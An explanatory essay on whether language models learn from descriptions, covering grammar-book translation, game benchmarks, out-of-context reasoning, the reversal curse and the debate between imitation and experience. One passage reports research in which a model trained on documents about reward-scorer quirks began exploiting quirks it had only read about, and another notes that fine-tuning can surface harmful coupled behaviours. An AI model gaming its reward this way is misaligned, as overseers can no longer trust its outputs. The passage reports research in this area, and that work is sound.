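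Yiu and colleagues supported this with a test of invention. Children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is closely associated with a compass but useless for the job, while a teapot has a round base to trace. Adults and children as young as three usually chose the teapot, but the models of the time did so less often. The result is now old and is weak evidence about current models. Yiu and colleagues left room for later models to do better by putting the word "yet" in their title.

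In 2025, Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended the argument. They compared large models with markets and bureaucracies as well as print, because all of them condense what many people know into a form that others can use. On this view, it is more useful to ask how such a technology changes society than whether it is an intelligent agent.

One reply is that a language model can do things with its contents that a library cannot. Millière and Buckner consider the suspicion that a model only looks up stored answers, like the machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which a large team had filled with a suitable response to every possible question. They concede that models sometimes repeat long passages from their training data, but argue that models also blend patterns into something new. In another interview with Patel, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine gave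 the example that a language model can write a whole recipe in the phonetic alphabet, which people use almost exclusively to write down how single words sound.

Prediction also favours the truth more than the comparison with a library suggests. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people who describe an event get a detail right, and the other 400 are split evenly among 40 different mistakes. A model that predicts the next description will give the true detail a probability of 0.6 and each mistake only 0.01. The gap is this large because the mistakes differ. If 600 people repeat the same false rumour, the model will give the rumour the highest probability, and the text may contain no evidence that it is wrong.

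That is probably not a fundamental difference from people, since most people who believe that the Earth goes round the sun have never checked. People can check many other beliefs by acting on them, though, which a model that only reads cannot do. The cultural-technology view therefore describes pretraining well, but it fits less well once a model can run an experiment, or find a new proof and have a computer verify it.

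### A child's words and a model's

The amount of text matters too. According to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), children hear 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while modern language models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. These models therefore get 10,000 to a million times as many words as a child.

Feng and colleagues trained small models on what individual children had heard, using transcripts of videos filmed from the point of view of children between 6 and 36 months old. The children came from 20 English-speaking families, and the transcripts averaged about 142,000 tokens per family, or 2.8 million in total. The researchers tested the models on pairs of sentences, checking whether they assigned the better one a higher probability, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

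| Training data for a small GPT-2 model | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 55% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 67% | 50% |

Training on more words improved the models' grammar but not their knowledge of which events are plausible. The models may have had too little data, since even the combined data come to less than a third of the lowest estimate of what one child hears. Models trained on up to 200 million words of simple dialogue written by GPT-4 improved more on meaning and world knowledge. Parents' speech may also leave out what these models needed, since parents seldom describe what a child can see. A two-year-old knows that a dropped cup falls, probably from seeing it happen.

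The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. It tests how far better methods can close the gap between children and models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many teams tried showing a model easy text before hard text, as one might teach a child, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better. One winning team trained its model by reinforcement learning, through interaction with a larger teacher model. Models that also learned from images remained hard to train. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

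The organisers also found a limit that matters for Park's conjecture. They wanted to test the small models by giving them instructions in the context, but concluded that models with so little training can't reliably learn from it. Research they cite found that the circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least 25 times as many words as a young child hears, yet children can act on a warning the first time they hear it. Children must therefore bring something to language that these models lack, and the obvious candidates are their instincts and first-hand experience.

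### Models that learn from more than text

Researchers can't use the leading models of 2026 to determine how much a model can learn from text alone, because these models also train on other kinds of data. Google has trained its Gemini models on text, images, audio and video since the first version in 2023, so a Gemini model may have learned what a crow looks like from pictures.

Developers also use reinforcement learning after pretraining, for example by rewarding a model when its program passes a test. A model that writes a program, sees it fail and tries something else is having an experience in Park's sense, with observations, actions and rewards. So some of the programming skill of a model trained this way comes from its own experience. Patel made a similar point to Sutton, arguing that a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had evidently acquired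 the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions doesn't require learning how the physical world behaves.

Lupyan and colleagues note that the further training is small compared with pretraining and works only because the model has already learned so much from text. This suggests that people's writing provides most of a model's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much the further training contributes. That contribution has grown as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

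Even a model that has seen only text may do well on a test because it saw the questions during training, which Millière and Buckner compare to a student finding the answer key online. Researchers can avoid this by using new questions. To isolate what models learn from text, they also need models with no other training, such as the Llama-2 model that Gurnee and Tegmark studied.

### Learning from video instead

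To test whether language matters, Lupyan and colleagues propose training some networks on language and others only on data without it, then comparing them on the same abilities with versions of the tasks that need no words. If the networks trained without language did as well at analogy or at understanding other minds, language would not be necessary for those abilities. Video is the natural choice for the data without language, since it is plentiful and shows how things move and what people do.

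In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, an essay published in his newsletter *Learning and Control* in June 2025, Levine asked why language models had succeeded where video models had failed. Some had hoped that a network predicting video would learn about the physical world much as people do, but such networks had not developed anything like the abilities of language models. Levine's explanation was that people had already learned from the world and written down the results, so language models could copy some of people's ways of representing it without having to do the hard part, discovering how people came by them. He called this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

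He explained the difficulty with video to Patel by imagining a camera pointed out of a window. To predict everything the camera will record, a network could learn how pedestrians behave or how water droplets move in the clouds, and it could spend endless effort on the clouds without ever learning about the pedestrians. A person writing about the scene would already have picked out what matters to people.

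Levine and Lupyan agree about why text is so useful but draw different conclusions. Lupyan and colleagues argue that people also owe much of their intelligence to what others have put into language, so a machine that learns from it is learning in a human way. Levine argues that the models have copied the results of human learning without the ability to learn as people do. His argument weighs more against the claim about machines than against the claim that language carries people's experience, since he doesn't doubt that language passes on a great deal.

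Video models have improved since the essay. In September 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the video generator Veo 3 could do tasks it wasn't trained for, such as finding the edges of objects and solving simple mazes. But Veo 3 takes written instructions, and its training data pair videos with text, so it isn't the language-free network that Lupyan and colleagues have in mind. The planning models from LeCun's group come closer, because they predict a simplified representation and can ignore details such as water droplets. So far they have shown skill at controlling robots, but not at analogy or understanding other minds, the abilities in dispute.

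The difference between text and video would matter less if networks came to represent the world in the same way whatever they learned from. Researchers at MIT proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models should do this, because text and images are like shadows of one world, according to Quanta Magazine. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports that scientists there have since found a more nuanced picture. Balestriero and LeCun also found only partial agreement between text and image models in their matching tests.

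The Decoder describes experiments by Meta and New York University in which researchers trained models from scratch on text, images and video together. The researchers consider text a "lossy compression of reality" and point out that good text is running out.

Levine expects video to become more useful once a learner has a task. He asked Patel to imagine watching recordings of every kind of sport for a year, then finding out that he had to play tennis. Someone who knew this from the start would have paid attention to the tennis players' footwork and grip. A robot with a job to do could learn from other people's recordings in the same way, whereas predicting the next frame doesn't by itself train a network to focus on the racket more than the crowd.

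## Whether language models act on what they are told

Language models have learned a great deal from people's text, but Park's definition concerns what a learner does with a description. A postman who can repeat his colleague's warning but still walks up to the door has not learned from it. The matched test, which compares the effect of an experience with the effect of a description, suits language models because they are easy to copy.

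Researchers can put a description in a trained model's context, or they can change the model's weights by training it further on the description. The two methods have produced very different results.

### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any presence on the web, so language models learn almost none of it in pretraining. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang into models' contexts, along with a word list and example sentences, and asked them to translate. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one:

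chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the sequences in the model's translation that also appear in the correct one, and R is the share of the sequences in the correct translation that the model produced. If P is 0.5 and R is 0.4, the score is about 42.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model tested by Tanzer's team scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang, while a person scored 57.0 on the same task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the entire book in its context, later reached 59.1. This looked like strong support for the carrying claim, since a model had apparently learned a language by reading about it.

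But a grammar book contains translated example sentences as well as explanations, and the model might have learned mostly from the examples. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They gave a smaller Gemini model only the examples, only the explanations, both or neither, and scored its translations with a version of chrF that also counts short sequences of words.

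| What the model had in its context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 19.8 points and the explanations raised it by 11.6, about 59% as much. For translation from Kalamang, the figure was about 67%. But the explanations were more than four times as long as the examples, and they may have helped mainly because they mention Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that a model's score depended closely on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in its context. After accounting for this, they found no significant advantage from the explanations.

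Sumers and colleagues found the reverse with people, who learned complicated rules about coloured shapes better from language than from demonstrations. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because linguists write grammars for other linguists, not for learners, and because a translator who knows the words but not the grammar can still score quite well. In a test that depends more on grammar, the model had to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function. It got 21.0% right with the explanations alone and 45.4% with the examples. When Aycock and colleagues added a short list of the language's grammatical features to the examples, accuracy rose slightly, to 46.1%, so the model could use a little grammar in a compact form.

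Later studies mostly found the same. Shaw and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 16.1 on Kalamang with no material, 40.5 with the grammar, 54.2 with example sentences and 55.1 with both. They also tested Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in and around north-east Nigeria, and had native speakers judge the translations. Examples again helped most. The grammar alone was better than no material but still did not work well, and the translations conveyed the meaning better than they followed the rules of the language.

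Models can get better through practice at using reference material about an unfamiliar language. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a model with four billion weights a mixture of dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for each sentence it had to translate. The model wrote several translations, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. For example, if four translations score 20, 30, 30 and 40, the model becomes more likely to write translations like the one that scored 40 and less likely to write ones like the one that scored 20.

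After practising on other languages, the model raised its score on Kalamang, which it had not trained on, from 26 to 35. Its average over five such languages rose from 18 to 27. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce correct translations of the same sentences, lowered the average to 9. Fine-tuning worked better than practice only on languages in the training set and their close relatives. Rewarding the model for results seems to have taught it to look things up, while showing it the answers taught it particular languages. People also have to learn how to use dictionaries and grammar books.

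### Manuals for games

In 2012, S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay published a program that played the strategy game *Civilization II* using the game's official manual. The program simulated many possible continuations of the game, and a neural network picked out the sentence of the manual that seemed most relevant to the position. Its only feedback came from the game, so it had to learn by playing which sentences were useful and how to use them. It won far more often with the manual than without it.

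This differs from what Park describes, because the postman hears about the dog once, whereas the program needed many games to learn how to use the words. Colas and colleagues explain that programs which learn to use language through reinforcement typically need thousands of games accompanied by text, and can't use a new message that they see only once.

Pretraining removes this obstacle, since a language model has already learned what most of the words mean. In 2023, Yue Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the research paper that introduced *Crafter*, a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies. Without practising the game, GPT-4 outscored reinforcement learning programs that had trained on it for a million steps. The paper was not the only reason, since *Crafter* resembles *Minecraft*, and GPT-4's training data surely included a great deal about that game.

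In any well-known game, advice a model learned in pretraining is hard to separate from advice it received later. OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Players have published complete guides to that game, so the model had probably learned from one before it started playing.

An agent must also be capable enough to use advice. The language model that played alone in Colas and colleagues' experiment did not benefit significantly from human messages because it could not plan well enough to act on them. More recent agents do benefit from written guidance, such as the skill files that people prepared for them.

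### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of games that come without a manual. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the shapes represent. Because the games are new, no guide to them can have been in the pretraining data.

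The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with the number that people needed. About 500 members of the public set this standard by playing the games. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as they did.

ARC Prize tests the leading models with two kinds of *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other kind, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses older parts of a long session.

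| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The scores up to July come from Zeng and colleagues, those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

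With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra turned what it saw into compact notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize also let it run its own programs, it wrote a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting patrol movements.

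Zeng and colleagues got a similar improvement from older models without changing their weights. Their harness makes the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it, though the researchers replayed low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The method resembles Colas and colleagues' program, which also tested possible sets of rules by running them.

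These models can therefore learn the rules of a small new world from their own experience, and faster than most people. In Park's scheme this is Level 2 learning. It doesn't count against the machine claim, because the models had already learned from a vast amount of human text, including text about mazes, keys, programming and how to test a hypothesis. Networks that haven't read anything do worse on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. On the same leaderboard, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% with a language model of 176 billion weights. Because the two networks also differ in size, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from reading.

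ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-level intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life.

### Descriptions in the training data

A language model can usually follow a rule in its context immediately. Current chatbots, for example, will answer in German if told to. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could also act on such information if it appeared in their training data instead.

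*Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, in a prompt that did not mention German. If the description had changed the model's behavior, the model should have replied in German.

After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 did what the descriptions implied at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Five passes through the training data worked no better than one. The model succeeded more often only when the researchers rewrote each description in many different ways, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Models were also better at recalling a description than at acting on it.

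Examples affect the weights more reliably. Developers routinely teach a model to answer in a certain style by fine-tuning it on answers in that style, and this can change more of the model's behavior than they intended. According to *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to behave in other ways as if it were living in the 19th century.

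Models can also infer a description from examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models learned from examples to take the risky option in every choice. They could then describe themselves as risky when asked, although nothing in the training had described them that way. In a 2024 experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could name the city, though no single distance was enough to identify it. Park's definition requires a description to take the place of an experience. These models did the reverse, producing a description from something closer to experience.

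By 2025, training a model on descriptions could change its behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. According to the documents, these programs gave higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers then rewarded the model for including some of these features, and it began to include others that it had only read about.

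In this case the descriptions stated what would earn a reward, and the training made that information useful to the model. *Behavioral Couplings* reports that when documents attribute two behaviours to the same character, fine-tuning a model to show one can bring out the other, even if the other is harmful. A description may therefore be stored in the weights with no visible effect until some later experience makes it relevant. A test given right after the model has read the description would miss this.

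Another approach is to turn descriptions into examples before training. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used grammar books to produce artificial sentences, then trained translation models on them. The best Kalamang model learned to put adjectives and nouns in the right order for English, but when it encountered an unfamiliar word, it repeated other words or made something up. A model for Tuatschin, a dialect of Romansh, translated the word for "June" as "weeder" because the word comes from a verb meaning "to weed". The model had learned how the language builds words but had not been given the meaning of this one.

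Some experiments have compared putting material in a model's context with training the model on the same material. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on the Kalamang book's example sentences, and it did 6 to 12 points worse than when it had the sentences in its context. Fine-tuning worked much better for a small model designed for translation. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang after about an hour of training on one processor, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its context. The disadvantage of fine-tuning therefore depends on the model and the task, and it can disappear when the material is example sentences.

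### The reversal curse

In a second paper from 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but not who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The researchers called this failure the *reversal curse* and found signs of it with real facts too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

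The training objective explains the gap. When a model trains on a sentence that goes from A to B, the penalty falls if the model gives B a higher probability after A. It does not fall if the model gives A a higher probability after B, because B never comes first in that sentence. The model learns to continue a text, whereas a person who believes the sentence learns something about both the composer and the music.

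The reversal curse affects what a model can do with second-hand experience. Suppose a model has trained on the report "A dog bit me at the house with the green gate". The bite comes before the gate in this sentence, but a postman needs the information in the other order, because he sees the gate before he meets the dog.

A model that can see the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne in its context will answer questions about it in either direction. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same invented facts to compare learning from context with fine-tuning. Models generalised better from facts in their context, especially when a question reversed the fact. The researchers then had a model draw conclusions from the facts while they were in its context. Adding these conclusions to the fine-tuning data closed much of the gap.

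The reversal curse persists in models that learn by plain fine-tuning on statements in one direction, but developers can work around it, most obviously by including each fact in several forms. Pretraining already does this for facts that many people have written about, but models may still fail to reverse rare ones. Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a good test, since articles about the curse have repeated the example in both directions.

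People can have this problem too. Someone who has learned foreign words by translating them into English often struggles to translate the English words back. But a person who hears one sentence about a dog and a gate doesn't need to hear it again in reverse.

### When the context ends

A model's context is the better place for a description, but it is temporary. GPT-6 Astra's weights do not change when it masters a game, so if someone starts a new session without its notes, it has to work out the rules again.

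The gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses gives an idea of how much is lost when a model has to depend on its own notes. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with the adapter that preserved its reasoning. At a low setting, the gap was much wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. The notes describe the model's own experience, and the same model writes and reads them, so the loss can't come from differences in vocabulary or taste between writer and reader.

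OpenAI had found the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model's scores were low at first, but they tripled when the company turned on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and another that condensed long sessions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness.

Agents can also keep files. Frieder's agent for ARC-AGI-3 tests ideas about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. It records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any programs worth reusing, and it keeps these files when its context fills up and it has to start a new context. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without any training of the model's weights on the test games.

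As of late 2026, writing things down is therefore the most successful way for models to learn after deployment. People can read the files, correct mistakes or delete private information, and the model that thousands of other customers use stays the same. If a developer let the weights change with every conversation, it would have to check repeatedly that the model was still safe. But an agent that relies on notes must find and reread the right one whenever it needs it, whereas a person who has learned to avoid a dog doesn't have to look it up.

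Researchers are working on ways to make the lessons permanent. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) trained a model to write its own study material. When they fine-tuned it on a new passage unchanged, it answered questions about the passage hardly any better than before. When it first wrote out what followed from the passage and then trained on that, it answered far more of them correctly without seeing the passage. As it learned more passages, though, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones. This *catastrophic forgetting*, which happens because the same weights store many different things, is an old problem for neural networks.

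*Cartridges* (2025) trains a compact stored form of a long document, which a model can load instead of rereading the full text. This method falls between putting the document in the context and training it into the weights. *SIEVE* (2026) aims to teach a model from natural-language instructions by changing its weights, using few examples. Both include a test on the Kalamang book, which researchers have now used to test several ways of getting a description into a model.

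### How far the models meet Park's definition

No language model or person meets the definition as Park wrote it. How well a language model meets the graded version depends on where the description is.

A leading model of 2026 does much of what Park asked for when it has a description in its context. It can follow a rule immediately after being told it once, and combine it with what happens next. The best figures for how well descriptions replace other kinds of evidence are partial. In Aycock and colleagues' test, explanations had roughly 60% of the effect of examples, mostly because of the words they contained. The test used a small model from 2024, and its examples were also text, so it did not compare explanations with first-hand experience.

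A model learns much less well from a description trained into its weights than a person does from being told. The postman needed one conversation, but a model may need to read the same thing in many different wordings. It may also be unable to use the information in reverse, or may remember a statement without acting on it.

ARC-AGI-3 would make a good matched test. One copy of a model could play the first three levels of a game, a second could read only the first copy's notes, and a third could read notes from a different game. The experimenter would then count the actions each copy took on the fourth level. If the second copy needed nearly as few actions as the first, the notes would have conveyed most of what the first copy learned by playing.

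Such a test would still not cover the part of the conjecture about reward. In the experiments with translation and games, the model already had a goal, and the text described how to reach it. Marks and colleagues came closer, because their documents described what would earn a reward, but they also rewarded the model for acting on some of those documents. Park's planned experiment with the hot red ball would cover this part, because the agent that only hears about the ball is not instructed to avoid it.

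## Whether learning from people is a foundation or a limit

A skill file can only contain what its writer knows. Pretraining text has far more writers, but a model that learns by predicting their text may still learn only what those writers collectively know. Learning from people would then give a machine a good start but also set a limit, which a machine learning from its own experience might exceed.

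### The argument for an era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that AI is about to pass this limit. Silver led the DeepMind team that built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human data is running out. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality text that can still improve a strong model.
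2. Imitating people can make a machine competent at many things, but probably can't make it superhuman in many important fields. New theorems and technologies are missing from the data because nobody has found them yet.
3. An agent that acts and sees the results can produce new data, which gets better as the agent does.

They conclude that experience will become the main source of improvement and eventually dwarf human data.

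LeCun's figures support the claim that text is running out, since a typical model already trains on about as many tokens as the lower estimate of all public text. The shortage is worse for stronger models, because a model that already knows chemistry learns nothing from a school chemistry book that could teach a weak model a lot. But developers can still get more out of the text they have, as Balestriero and LeCun did by having a model rewrite Wikipedia.

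A model can outperform the people it learns to imitate. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the games of weak chess players, and it sometimes played better than any of them. A network that learns to predict all the players can choose the most popular move and so avoid most of their individual blunders. If each player finds the right move 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority choice of five players is right 68% of the time, and that of 101 players about 98% of the time. But choosing the most popular move can't find a move that never occurs to any of the players.

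Silver and Sutton's main example for the claim about experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also want to base agents' rewards on measured results, such as a pupil's exam marks or a patient's heart rate. Developers often reward a language model according to an expert's opinion of its answer, so the model can't discover a method that the expert underrates. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, someone eats a cake and says how tasty it was. That is a report of another person's reward, like the friend's report about cola, so their agent would still learn from other people's experience through language. They add that experience and human data aren't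 exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience.

### AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by playing itself. In 2017, Silver and colleagues replaced it with AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and no human games. It learned as follows:

1. A network looks at the board and gives a probability p to each move. It also estimates the result as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
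2. Before each move, the program uses the network to search ahead, which produces better probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides to the end and records the result as z, which is 1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part is large when the network's prediction of who would win was far from the result. If it estimated 0.6 and then lost, this part is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The second part is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those the search produced. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search. Whenever the network improves, the search improves too, so the search remains stronger than the network.

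After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on expert games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then came to prefer others. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, a simple capturing sequence that people teach to beginners.

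In Go, then, a machine can surpass people without learning from them. But the rules of Go provide a complete simulator, so the program could play millions of games without risk, always against an opponent of its own strength, and every game had a clear winner. Silver and Sutton concede that such agents did not succeed in moving from closed problems like this to open-ended ones, where the goals are many and hard to define. They write that training on human text gave AI the breadth that self-play had not.

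Experience also covers only the situations a learner gets into. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned largely by self-play. Their program, which amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by surrounding KataGo's stones in a way that KataGo had rarely met in its own games. An amateur who studied the trick could use it too.

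### Whether imitation is a good place to start

In his September 2025 interview with Sutton, Patel suggested a compromise. A model could first learn enough from text to get some answers right, then learn from experience which of its answers were right.

This is attractive because it can make rewards frequent enough to learn from. Suppose solving a problem takes 20 steps, with ten options at each and only one correct. A learner that chooses at random will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost certainly never get a reward. If reading has taught it to choose the right option 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts and can learn from those successes.

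Sutton rejected the idea that imitation supplies prior knowledge. In his view, prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, so there has to be a truth to check it against. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, but a model that only predicts text has no such standard for what it should say. Sutton also argued that such a model has no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world.

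These objections are strongest against a model that has only been pretrained. Once a developer rewards the model for correct proofs or working programs, training has a goal and a way to check the model's guesses, and what it learned from text becomes prior knowledge in Sutton's sense.

His other objection comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, where he argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but then lost to general methods that could use more computing power. Language models combine the two, using enormous amounts of computing power and containing enormous amounts of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why such systems couldn't start from a language model, Sutton replied that in principle they could, but that starting from human knowledge had always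 turned out badly in practice. He suggested this was because researchers get locked into their approach, but admitted he was speculating.

Sutton also thinks that copying knowledge between machines is much more important than learning from people. Every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but engineers could copy what one machine has learned into the next. He warns, though, that a machine that reads another's knowledge straight into its own mind might take in something that changes or destroys it. Learning from descriptions has an advantage here, because a person who hears a lie can at least doubt it.

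In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel agreed that today's models lack continual learning but argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. He compared pretraining to fossil fuels, a necessary step toward something that lasts longer.

The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose a model guesses the next word and gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches w, the word a person wrote, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is P(w), the probability it gives to that word. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to increase P(w), while pretraining changes them to increase log P(w). The two directions of change, written with the symbol ∇, are related by

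∇P(w) = P(w) × ∇log P(w)

Both methods push the weights in the same direction, but reinforcement learning pushes more weakly when the model gives the word a low probability. If P(w) is 0.001, the model samples the word about once in a thousand tries, so the average push is a thousandth as strong. Turing made a similar objection to teaching a child a poem by hitting him for each wrong guess.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning give different results when people disagree. If 70% of writers use one word and 30% another, pretraining teaches a model to give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while a model that maximizes a reward for matching the writers' words will always use the more common one. Patel is right that the methods are related, but Sutton mainly objects to where the reward comes from. Matching what someone wrote is a different goal from getting something to work, whichever method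 a developer uses.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Patel and Sutton argued before language models began solving famous open problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Hundreds more results followed in October.

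*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a proof from early November by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI). The conjecture concerns how much of a long string of 0s and 1s a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question about it. Quantum computers can sometimes read exponentially less than ordinary ones, but most of the known cases depend on the string having a rare pattern. The theorem rules out an exponential advantage on random strings.

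A research system using a non-public Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The proof builds on ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case in August, wrote that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work."

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct, after checks that included comparing the theorem with the standard statement of the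 hypothesis and running the proof through several independent checkers.

People contributed to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis directly and through the training text. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a number theorist told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

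Still, the models went beyond what people had taught them, because no text they learned from contained these proofs. In *The Refutability Gap*, Elchanan Mossel warns that nobody can confirm that a model's finding is new if its training data can't be searched. This is a serious worry for minor results but much less of one for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had sought a proof for more than 160 years and would have noticed one.

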